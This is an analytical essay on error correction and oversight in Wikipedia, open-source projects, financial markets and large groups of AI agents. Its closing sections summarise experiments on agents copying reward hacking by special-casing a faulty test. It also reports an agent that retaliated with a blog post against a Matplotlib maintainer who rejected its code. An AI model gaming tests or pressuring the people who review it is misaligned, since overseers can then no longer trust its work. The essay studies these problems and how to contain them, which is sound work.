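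These tools will mostly catch people who are careless or don't know the rules, who may account for a large share of the problem. A person can get past the paste warning by deleting the telltale data. The bot policy's requirements for approval and a named operator work well for people who want permission, but an agent that uses an ordinary account and never mentions that it is an agent may get past them.

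Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, would give AI agents a narrower job. In AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, he suggests that they could alert editors to news that would otherwise go unnoticed, but he would not let them edit directly because they aren't reliable enough. Agents might help editors in the same way with the checking that now takes the most effort. An agent could open every source that a new article cites and flag the claims that the source doesn't support, which might have exposed the Bicholim conflict hoax in its first week. Editors would have to limit the agent's false alarms, as they do with ClueBot NG, because a volunteer would have to read the source after each alarm.

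## Open-source software: many reviewers and overloaded maintainers

Anyone may read, copy and alter the code of an open-source program, but a change usually enters the official version only after someone with authority over the project accepts it. Wikipedia, by contrast, publishes an edit first and checks it afterwards. Reviewing software changes first makes sense because a bad line in a widely used program can expose millions of computers to attack, whereas a bad Wikipedia edit misleads the readers of one article.

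### From proposal to release

Suppose a volunteer notices that a calendar program gets leap years wrong. The volunteer copies the code, corrects it and submits a pull request, a proposal that shows every changed line. The project's computers automatically run its tests, short programs that check, for instance, that 29 February 2028 falls on a Tuesday. Other contributors read the change and may ask for revisions. A maintainer, who can change the official version, then accepts or rejects it. Accepted changes reach users in the next release, often through a distributor that packages the program for a particular operating system.

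Contributors who lose a dispute can rarely appeal, since maintainers have the last word in most projects. But open-source licences let anyone copy the whole project and develop a rival version, called a fork. In late 2014, leading developers of Node.js, a system that runs many web servers, forked it because they disliked how the company in charge was managing it. The two versions reunited in 2015 under an independent foundation. The threat of a fork restrains maintainers mainly when many people share the grievance, because a fork that nobody joins has no effect. AI agents could keep a fork going far more easily than volunteers can, but someone would have to repair the same flaw in every version.

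### How many people actually look

The programmer Eric Raymond made the best-known case for open development in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997): "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He meant that if enough people examine a program, every flaw will be obvious to somebody. If only one reader in a thousand would spot a flaw, two independent readers would have a 0.2% chance of finding it, while ten thousand would almost certainly find it.

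*Convergent Contemporary Software Peer Review Practices* (Rigby and Bird, 2013) compared open-source projects such as Linux and Apache with projects at Google and Microsoft, and found that all of them had settled on about two reviewers for a typical change. Many more people could read the code after its release, but most of them just use it.

*Secure Open Source Collaboration* (Meneely and Williams, 2009) examined one version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to contain a security flaw as files that fewer had changed. This is a reason not to assume that a file has been well checked because many developers have worked on it. It doesn't show that extra developers do harm, since big, complicated files probably have both more developers and more flaws.

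### Heartbleed: code that everyone used

OpenSSL is a library (code that other programs reuse) that encrypts traffic for much of the web. At the end of 2011, one of its developers reviewed and accepted a new feature from a doctoral student. Neither noticed that the feature lacked a check, and this let outsiders read fragments of a server's memory, sometimes including passwords. The flaw, later named Heartbleed, was released in March 2012 and remained in the code for two years, until engineers at Google and the Finnish security company Codenomicon independently found it in spring 2014. By then it affected around half a million websites.

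OpenSSL had one full-time developer at the time and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Some of the world's richest companies depended on the code, and each could assume that somebody else was reading it, much as Sah and Stiglitz's checkers relax when others are also checking. Anyone was allowed to read the code, but nobody had both the time and a reason to do it. After Heartbleed, technology companies pledged millions of dollars to neglected projects, and another group of developers forked OpenSSL and removed large amounts of old code.

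### XZ Utils: a contributor who earned trust

Unlike Heartbleed, which was an honest mistake, the XZ Utils attack of 2024 was the work of a dishonest contributor. XZ Utils is a file-compression tool that comes with most versions of Linux, and one unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin, had looked after it for years. In late 2021, an account named Jia Tan began sending in useful changes. Other accounts, with almost no history elsewhere, complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed Collin, who had mentioned mental health problems, to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 published a release that contained a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers.

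About five weeks later, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to the backdoor before it reached the stable versions of the main Linux distributions. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the account.

Review failed here because the attacker had become one of the reviewers. Openness helped in the end because Freund could trace the delay to code that strangers had written, which would have been much harder with a closed product. But Freund wasn't looking for a backdoor, and a slightly faster one might have gone unnoticed. One lucky catch is also very weak evidence of how many similar attacks have gone undetected.

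The attack took more than two years of useful work on one project. An operator with AI agents could build the same kind of record in a hundred projects at once, and could also use agents to play the impatient bystanders.

### Reports that cost nothing to write

AI has already made ordinary participation much easier. The first projects to suffer were those that invited strangers to report security flaws, such as curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. curl had paid rewards for valid reports since April 2019. According to Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, more than 15% of reports used to describe real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. Stenberg says in etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties* that the project had to slow the flood of reports "in order not to drown".

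LWN, a Linux and open-source news site, lists what Stenberg tried before ending the rewards. He asked reporters to declare on a form whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Bans didn't stop anyone willing to open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked a little better. The project stopped paying rewards on 31 January 2026, as *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced. In its notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, curl concluded that the rewards had tempted people to invent flaws and had overloaded the project.

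Suppose a valid report earns $1,000 and an AI-written one costs $1 to produce. Someone who sends 200 reports makes a profit if just one is right, and if each of the others takes an hour to refute, the maintainers lose five working weeks. Shavell's appeal fee addressed the same imbalance, and a deposit refunded to honest reporters might work here. But it would also deter students and volunteers, who have found many real flaws. When curl stopped paying rewards, it removed the motive for bad reports but also some of the motive for good ones.

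Many AI-assisted reports are good. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred that had led to corrections. In the month curl ended its bounty, OpenSSL fixed twelve security flaws, all reported by the AI company AISLE. But people still have a lot of sorting to do, even when the reports come from good systems. When curl's maintainers reviewed five flaws reported by an Anthropic model, they confirmed one, classed another as an ordinary bug and rejected three as false alarms.

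Unwanted code has caused similar trouble. In January 2026 the drawing-tool project tldraw began automatically closing pull requests from outsiders, and the developer of Ghostty, a terminal program, built a system in which existing participants vouch for newcomers. Both measures protect maintainers' time, but they also reduce the number of people who review the code, and Raymond's argument depends on having many reviewers.

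In February 2026, an AI agent acting largely on its own submitted a speed improvement to Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the project had reserved that task for human newcomers learning to contribute. The agent then looked up Shambaugh's past work and published a blog post accusing the maintainer of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh did not know who was running the agent and so had no owner to complain to. Wikipedia's bot rules avoid this problem by requiring a named operator.

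### PHP: a flaw found in 2024 and fixed in 2026

Torvalds, the creator of Linux, told Raymond that one person usually finds a problem and another understands it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge. The emergency at PHP in October 2026 suggests that the relative difficulty of the two is changing. PHP is a programming language used by as many as 70% of the world's websites, according to CBS News' *What to know about the PHP bug* (2026).

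*Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), from the nonprofit that supports the PHP language, the PHP Foundation, describes a flaw in how PHP handles running out of memory. A developer who was fixing a different problem found the first signs of it in 2024. Someone suggested that attackers might be able to exploit it, but nobody could show how, and more obviously serious problems took priority.

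The security team drew up several fixes. Constantin (2026) explains in *A structural failure* that one would have broken some existing programs, another would have made it easier to crash servers, and a third would have required changes to thousands of add-ons that other people maintained. The team decided by consensus and feared choosing wrongly, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames both the decision process and a lack of staff.

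Requiring consensus puts checks in series. Suppose each of five team members independently accepts a good repair 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time.

| Rule for five members | Good repair accepted | Bad repair accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All five must agree | 33% | 0.03% |
| A majority must agree | 94% | 6% |

Unanimity works well when rejecting a proposal leaves everyone safe, but rejecting a repair leaves the flaw in place, and 67% of good repairs fail under the first rule. The team has since begun moving to majority decisions. Copies of one AI model would probably agree much faster, but their agreement would be weaker protection against a bad repair.

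AI-assisted research ended the stalemate by showing what attackers could do. On 11 August 2026 a researcher at Calif, a security company, reported that the flaw could let outsiders run their own code on a server, and OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day. Heartbleed also had two discoverers, after going unnoticed for years. When defenders with similar tools find a flaw at the same time, attackers with those tools may soon find it too. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) recounts that Amazon saw some attacks before the flaws became public, either because skilled attackers had found the flaws themselves or because they had stolen the details.

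The repair was the PHP Foundation's top priority from August, but it still took 71 days. The project gave the fixes to the largest web hosts in advance and planned to publish them on 22 October. On 20 October the flaws' identification numbers leaked, and Calif accidentally posted a video of its attack working. The project released the fixes a day early. A developer sent in the final changes at 6:30 in the morning after four hours' sleep, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026). EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) reports that a volunteer prepared the packages that many users install.

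No wave of mass attacks followed in the first days, and Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. Whittaker credits this partly to the advance warning and partly to luck, since these flaws were hard to exploit. But in July, attackers studied a published fix for WordPress, a popular system for building websites, worked out the flaw it closed and were attacking sites in bulk less than two days later, according to ELLIO's *wp2shell in the wild under 48 hours from patch to mass exploitation*. A website whose owner hasn't installed a fix is therefore in more danger after its release than before. ELLIO runs decoy servers and sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in reporting attacks, but its timestamps are specific.

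The October release didn't fix everything either. In November, PHP repaired seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because an October fix had been incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

PHP's review queue keeps growing. Between 1 July and mid-October, its security team published 15 confirmed vulnerabilities and closed 106 other reports as harmless, duplicate or impossible to reproduce, but it still had a backlog (Daubois, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, 2026). Proposed changes to the code have almost doubled in a year without a matching rise in contributors, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Proposals Nearly Double as Contributor Growth Falls Behind* (2026). The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 contractors, most of them part-time.

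### Tests travel, trust doesn't

Automated tests are the easiest of an open-source project's checks to give to AI agents. A test gives the same result no matter who runs it or what they hope to find, and an agent can run thousands of tests before it submits anything. Once someone has written a test for a repaired flaw, it will catch the same mistake from any future contributor. But OpenSSL's tests missed Heartbleed because nobody had thought to test for it, and agents sometimes exploit a faulty test instead of solving the problem.

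Projects could use tests to filter reports as well. Daubois asks reporters to send the smallest script that triggers a flaw, and says that ruling out an AI-written report that doesn't reproduce takes as long as confirming a real one. A server could run the script automatically and return any report whose script fails to trigger the flaw. The person or agent who guessed wrong would then have to spend time on the report, instead of a maintainer. Maintainers would still have to judge how serious a genuine crash is, because some crashes occur only in configurations that nobody uses.

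PHP's team already uses AI to check reports and to group those with a common cause, but a person decides every case and writes or reviews every patch. This may partly reflect caution about current models. But the harder decisions require value judgments that testing can't settle. PHP's team had to choose between breaking old programs and burdening the authors of add-ons, and Shambaugh had to decide whether training newcomers mattered more than a faster chart. An agent could set out the options and estimate who would be affected, but someone still has to choose on behalf of the users, answer their complaints and maintain the result for years, and the project has to accept that person's right to do so.

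Reputation is even harder to transfer to agents. A programmer's record is useful because skills and habits change slowly and because a new identity means starting again. An agent's operator can replace the model or its instructions overnight and keep the account's history. It would be better to attach the record to the operator, as Törnberg's journal does, and to reset part of it whenever the model changes. But Jia Tan's record was genuine until the attack, so a good history should never be enough to let one party write and release a change alone.

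## When errors spread faster than institutions can correct them

A correction delay such as PHP's 71 days can be short or long, depending on how quickly the error does damage. Long before AI agents existed, machines in financial markets were making errors that spread faster than people could correct them. Regulators have reconstructed two of the worst failures almost second by second.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

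Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), completed the official account of the crash, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, in September 2010. It centres on the E-mini, a contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's timeline and adds an analysis of the day's E-mini trades.

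At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Prices were already volatile and buyers were becoming scarce. The company used a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. That rule is cautious if heavy trading means there are many willing buyers. But if fast trading firms pass the same 1,000 contracts among themselves ten times in a minute, the volume is 10,000, and the program sells another 900 contracts although nobody new wants to buy.

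By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Firms that buy and resell within the day absorbed some of them, but their combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts. Other traders bought E-minis while selling shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. At 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number that morning. The price fell by more than 1% in about half a second, partly because the fall triggered stop orders, standing instructions to sell once the price drops to a certain level. Each of those sales could push the price down to the next stop order.

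Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place until an auction had set a single reopening price. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price stabilised and soon began to rise.

The pause covered only the E-mini, and the damage kept spreading elsewhere. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 the E-mini had almost recovered, and so had most shares.

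The timing makes it reasonable to credit the pause, although we can't tell from a single event what would have happened without it. The role of the big sale is also disputed. Kirilenko and colleagues mention that the data company Nanex argued the seller never placed orders for immediate execution, while a later study found that half of the seller's orders were of that kind.

"The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market" reports as its main finding that high-frequency traders, the fastest firms in the market, did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. This suggests that monitoring individual agents could miss such events. AgentCity's automatic freeze, which looks for agents that depart from their usual behaviour, might not have flagged any of these traders.

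### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes a similar failure inside one company. Knight was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US shares. In late July 2012, a technician installing new software missed one of the eight computers that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges. That computer still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that had once switched the old code on. The old code could no longer detect when an order was complete, because in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares and had not retested the rest.

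On 1 August, 212 small customer orders reached the eighth computer, which kept trading long after it had filled them. In 45 minutes it made 4 million trades and left Knight with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

The company had several chances to limit the loss. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that referred to the fault, but nobody had the job of reading them. Once trading began, senior staff saw positions growing in an account with a $2 million limit. That limit wasn't connected to the system that sent the orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. The technology team looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix the fault, they removed the new software from the seven computers that were working correctly, so those computers began running the old code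 too.

The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. If the $2 million limit had stopped orders automatically, it would have done so within about a second, before anyone understood the problem. The SEC also concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. Knight settled without admitting or denying these findings.

Knight had received a warning ten months earlier, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in a live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send bad orders as well.

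### Halts, price limits and cancelled trades

Exchanges have three main ways to contain such errors. A circuit breaker stops trading automatically after a large price move. In the United States, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 halts all share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% halts it for the rest of the day. A price limit applies to one company's shares and prevents trades outside a band around their recent price. Exchanges can also cancel trades afterwards if the prices were obviously wrong.

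After the flash crash, the exchanges cancelled trades at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. A purchase at 59% below that price stood, but a buyer who had paid 61% less and already resold the shares could end up owing shares they no longer had. The possibility of cancellation may also discourage people from buying during a crash, when buyers are most needed.

Market-wide circuit breakers (MWCBs) halted US trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The MWCB Working Group, which exchanges and other market participants formed to review the breakers, concluded that the halts had apparently calmed the market without causing harm. But the exchanges were partly judging their own system, and the group had no similar market without halts for comparison.

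The main worry is that people will trade earlier if they know the threshold for a halt. An investor who must sell today has a reason to sell immediately if a halt looks likely, and those sales make the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues built a model in which volatility and trading rise sharply as the market nears the limit, and found support for it in market data. In the model, a circuit breaker also generally lowers prices, according to MIT Sloan. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found a related pull towards the price ceilings on individual shares. By one measure, this pull was six times as strong when the market index came within 3% of a circuit breaker, though only a small group of shares had reached their ceilings.

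China had the worst experience with circuit breakers. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the session lasted less than half an hour. Regulators then suspended the rule. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and made prices take longer to settle. The narrow gap between the thresholds probably made matters worse, because anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had to do so before the market fell another two percentage points.

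A pause seems to work best when the trouble is mechanical, such as a cascade of stop orders in a market that is briefly short of buyers. It can't do much about bad news. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the regulators' advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if a major news event moved the market.

AI agents could also produce a magnet effect. An agent that knows the group will soon reach its daily limit on deleting files may rush through deletions that it would otherwise consider more carefully. Operators could reduce this risk by varying the limit or keeping it secret, which a public market can't easily do.

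### A race between copying and correction

Suppose that one agent in a large AI collective adopts a bad shortcut and others copy it. If the number of agents using the shortcut grows at a constant rate g, and a correction reaches all of them at once after a delay τ, the number affected by then is

number affected = e^(gτ)

The delay is in the exponent, so doubling it squares the number of affected agents.

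Institutions often correct members one at a time. Whether a deviation spreads then depends on how many others each deviating agent influences before someone corrects it, which is the rate of influence multiplied by the delay. The deviation spreads if this number is above one and dies out if it is below one, because each round of copying is then smaller than the last. Epidemiologists use the same test for infectious diseases.

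The table uses an invented rate, in which each deviating agent influences three others per hour.

| Correction delay | Others influenced before each agent's correction | Agents affected if one correction reaches everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.75 | 2 |
| 20 minutes | 1 | 3 |
| 1 hour | 3 | 20 |
| 2 hours | 6 | 403 |

If each agent is corrected after 15 minutes, the first agent leads on average to only three more cases in total. If correction takes two hours, it leads on average to 6 new cases, then 36, then 216. The tipping point is a delay of 20 minutes, so an operator who works hard to cut the delay from two hours to one still won't stop the spread.

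The share of deviating agents that reviewers miss matters as much as how quickly they correct the rest. Suppose each deviating agent influences three others per hour. Reviewers correct 80% of deviating agents after 15 minutes but miss the other 20%, which keep deviating for two hours until their tasks end. The average deviating agent then influences 1.8 others (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 6), so the deviation spreads even though reviewers correct most agents quickly.

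Real groups are less uniform than this. Errors spread more slowly when few unaffected agents remain, and a senior agent whose summary reaches a thousand others can do far more harm than an average agent. Experiments are also needed to measure the rate of spread, and some have now measured how readily agents copy one another's cheating.

### Fast corrections based on old information

A strong correction can overshoot if its information is out of date, even though the formulas seem to favour the fastest possible response. Suppose a supervising program is supposed to keep 50 agents on a task and finds 90. Every minute it removes the surplus shown in its latest report, but that report is always a minute old.

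In the first minute, the program removes 40 of its 90 agents, which brings the number to the target of 50. The next report still shows the old surplus, so the program removes another 40 and leaves 10. Once the reports show the shortage, it adds 40 agents twice, which brings the number back to 90. The number will keep swinging between 10 and 90. If the program instead removed a quarter of the reported surplus each minute, the number would fall to 80, then 70, and settle gradually at 50.

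The selling program in the flash crash had a similar weakness, because it used the previous minute's trading volume as a guide to how much the market could absorb now. Knight's staff made a different mistake with the same result when they acted quickly on a wrong diagnosis and spread the fault to seven more computers.

An institution has to act quickly to stop an error from spreading, but take enough time to repair it properly. Separating the two decisions helps. The Chicago exchange's software stopped trading in the E-mini, which was easy to undo, and left traders to work out the right price. AgentCity's design makes the same division, with software to freeze a task and people to decide what happens next.

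### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the company launched the first ones, sending 2.7 million messages in the process.

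That is an average of more than eight messages a second, or about three an hour from each agent if the group was at full size throughout. A person who spent ten seconds on each message would need 7,500 hours to read them all, almost four years of full-time work, so humans could have corrected very little in the time. Peer review and appeals would be far too slow, and only something like Wikipedia's bots would keep up. The message rate doesn't measure how fast errors spread, because a message may influence nobody or everyone who reads it.

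OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it, so the final result did not depend on anyone reading the messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can repeat the check, so nobody has to trust the company about the mathematics. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimated that the translation would have taken people 132,800 hours. One reader replied that OpenAI's version cost $1 million to $2 million in computing, about a tenth of what that labour would cost.

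Lean can reject a false proof, but it can't detect whether an agent broke a rule while searching for a proof. To deal with rule-breaking, OpenAI relied on monitoring the agents and isolating them from other systems. Its account gives no figures for what the monitors caught.

OpenAI also divided its agents into groups whose members could communicate only with each other. It did this to get different approaches, but such divisions also slow the spread of errors, since a bad idea in one group can't reach the others directly. OpenAI later used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful findings from each group and pass them on. A mistake could have spread to every group at that point, so that step is an obvious place for a careful check.

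### Four remedies and their costs

In the invented example with a two-hour delay, each deviating agent influences six others. An operator could use four methods to bring that number below one or to limit the harm directly.

| Remedy | What it would take in the example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the agents | Cut their influence on one another to less than a sixth | Correct work slows down too |
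| Automate the checkers | Correct each agent in under 20 minutes | Checkers may share the agents' errors |
| Make actions provisional | Let no agent use another's work until someone reviews it | Every handover waits two hours |
| Cap what can happen before review | Set a fixed limit on spending, deletions or recipients | The limit blocks some legitimate large actions |

The simplest remedy is to slow the agents, and Wikipedia's limit of 20 edits a minute is an example. The spread of errors depends on how often agents influence one another, not on how fast they work, so agents could work at full speed and exchange results only every few hours. But a company that slows its agents when its rivals don't may lose business to them, which is why stock markets halt trading for everyone at once.

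Automated checkers are the only remedy that doesn't slow the agents down. They work very well when a program can verify the answer, as Lean does for proofs. On matters of judgement, they bring back the problem of correlated errors, and their false alarms add up. If 10,000 agents each take 100 actions an hour and a checker wrongly stops one action in a thousand, someone has to sort out 1,000 mistaken stops every hour.

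Open-source projects already treat every pull request as provisional. But the waits add up, and two-hour reviews would make a project with ten successive handovers take 20 hours longer. Agents could keep working while a review is pending and redo that work if the review fails, but the system would then have to record everything that depends on each provisional result. The cancelled trades of 2010 show how messy it is to undo something others have already acted on. Some actions, such as emailing a customer, can't be provisional.

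A cap is the most dependable protection against an error that nobody has foreseen, because it works even when nobody has diagnosed the error. It limits the loss to a known maximum, even if the error would otherwise grow exponentially. It has to apply to the group as well as to each agent, since 10,000 agents with a limit of $100 each can still spend $1 million. Enforcing a cap also requires counting, which is easy for money, deleted files and outgoing messages but hard for a misleading claim that agents repeat in their reports.

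### What people can still check

All four remedies leave open how much of the reviewing should be done by people. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, object to the common proposal to govern agents by adding automatic overseers. Each new layer, they argue, leaves less room for human decisions and makes the whole system harder to understand. They want people to lead audits and to record each agent's goals, so that responsibility can be traced to a person.

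Almeida and colleagues acknowledge in an opinion piece that machines decide far faster than people can oversee them, but they don't test a way around this. People would struggle to follow all of a large group's work, but they can check a random sample, as auditors do. Someone who reads 300 randomly chosen messages has a 95% chance of seeing a deviation that appears in 1% of all messages, however large the group is. If the deviation appears in only one message in 100,000, the chance is 0.3%. Sampling is therefore good for finding habits that have already spread, but rare and dangerous actions need a person's approval beforehand.

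OpenAI's researchers could guide 10,000 agents because they made only a few decisions. They gave different versions of the problem to different groups. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. Their ability to direct the work doesn't show that they would have noticed misconduct. An AI-written summary of the agents' work may also omit the part that matters, so reviewers need to see some of the original messages too.

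Knight's senior staff were looking at the right account at the right time, but their display didn't show its limit, and they had no clear instructions on when to disconnect the system. A human checkpoint for AI agents needs a display that shows the limits and clear instructions on when to stop the agents, and the agents have to wait for the human's decision.

Agents also have to refer cases to reviewers sparingly. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each case can decide about 20 a day, so a group of 10,000 agents with one reviewer can refer one case a day for every 500 agents. Ten reviewers would raise that to one for every 50. If the agents refer more cases than that, the backlog will keep growing unless the reviewers start approving requests without reading them.

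## Experiments on whether AI agents correct or copy each other's violations

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how readily agents copy reward hacking, the exploitation of flawed grading. The study consists of 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent. At least 80% of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

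### A test that no honest program passes

Each agent had to write a program and could run a set of tests before submitting it. One test in each set required a wrong answer. For example, a test for an addition program might require 2 and 3 to add up to 6. A correct program would fail that test, but an agent could cheat by adding a line that returns 6 whenever the inputs are 2 and 3. The instructions explicitly forbade this and told agents to write "ABORT" and explain the problem if they could not complete the task as specified.

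In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed all the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Because one test was faulty, the software labelled honest work "rejected" and cheating "accepted".

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In live teams, 94% cheated when the record showed a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. This gap probably exaggerates the record's effect, because some problems are easier to cheat on, and agents working on them were more likely both to see a teammate's cheat and to cheat regardless of it. Vaid removed this confound in later experiments by planting the records. One accepted cheat then raised cheating from 44% to 96%.

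The 44% is surprising, since those agents had seen no cheating. Vaid traced it to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be labelled accepted. The sentence only described the grading and didn't lift the ban on cheating. Among single agents who read it, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record and didn't read the sentence.

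### Rejected cheats still spread

The experiments also tested several ways of correcting a cheat. All figures below are for GPT-5.6 Luna, but they come from separate experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An accepted cheat | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, then a notice that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
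| A cheat with no label and the same warning | 20% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The audit notice also said that the cheat's author had been penalised, and two-thirds of agents still copied the cheat.

The AI reviewer was another copy of the workers' model, yet it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. This is good evidence that a copy can catch a violation when it is given an explicit rule and the offending code. But the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 workers who then saw it cheated. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats would stop the spread, which seems the obvious next experiment.

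Honest warnings worked much better when the cheat had no "accepted" label. Two warnings also worked better than one. When agents could see one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated if nobody objected, 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. Vaid sensibly recommends that warnings reach a team before the system accepts any work, although the experiments varied the label, not the timing.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem were also more likely to cheat on a second problem with an empty record. When they continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. An operator can therefore remove most of this effect by starting a new session.

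### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents each to test how far one agent's cheating could spread. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On one problem, the share of the remaining agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the planted honest agents also posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12%. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

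Copying doesn't explain all of this cheating. Each network had 191 unplanted agents, so 11% is about 21 of them, but only six could see the planted cheat. The others may have cheated because they saw honest teammates fail the faulty test. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail it, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. A grading error can therefore push many agents towards the same violation at once, even if none of them has seen another agent commit it.

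The spread of cheating also depended heavily on the task. On the second of the two problems used in the networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Each percentage is precise because it comes from thousands of agents, but two problems give little basis for predicting what would happen on other tasks.

### Permission or a method

Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. Agents may treat an "accepted" label as permission, because it shows what the group tolerates. Or agents stuck on an impossible test may simply find code in the record that passes it.

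The permission explanation fits the effect of the labels, since agents copied an identical cheat far more often when it was labeled as accepted. It also fits the effect of the sentence about grading, which gave agents no method for cheating. In their written reasoning, agents often cited the acceptance as their reason for cheating, although such reasoning can omit the real causes of a model's behavior. The method explanation fits the finding that most agents copied a cheat that had been automatically labeled as rejected. Both explanations are probably partly right. Accurate labels would be enough to stop the spread if permission were the only cause, but the results suggest that operators also have to take the cheat out of view.

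*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) adds some support for the method explanation. The researchers trained small models on coding tasks with a weak grader until the models learned to cheat, then showed the cheats to other models. In one test, a clean model combined the work of one cheating and three honest coders into a final answer. It sometimes kept the cheat if no honest solution had passed the grader, but almost never if one had. Vaid's agents never had an honest solution that passed, because none could.

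The two studies differ on which models copy cheats most readily. Vaid showed Claude Opus 5.5 an accepted cheat in 84 cases, and it reported the faulty test every time, while the OpenAI models all cheated more after seeing one. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats in 52% to 85% of its submissions, depending on how many examples it saw. Claude Opus 5 did so in 15% to 17%, and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%. But when GPT-5.5's first attempt failed and it could try again with the test results, it cheated in 14.5% of cases after seeing three examples. Some of the difference between the studies may come from the model versions and some from the kind of cheat. A model's record in one experiment is therefore weak evidence about how it will behave in another.

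Hu and colleagues also derive a threshold for when cheating grows, similar to the test for infectious diseases. Suppose each coder sees k examples of code that passed the grader, and a small share x of those examples are cheats. The chance of seeing one cheat is then about kx. If θ is the chance that a coder who sees one cheat copies it, and u is the chance that a coder who sees none passes honestly, the share of cheats among passing work changes each round by a factor of

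R = kθ / u

Cheating spreads if R is above one and dies out if R is below one. With five examples, a 15% chance of copying and a 50% chance of honest success, R is 1.5. If honest success rises to 90%, R falls to 0.83, because good solutions crowd out the cheats. The formula assumes that agents never cheat without an example, but Vaid's agents often did.

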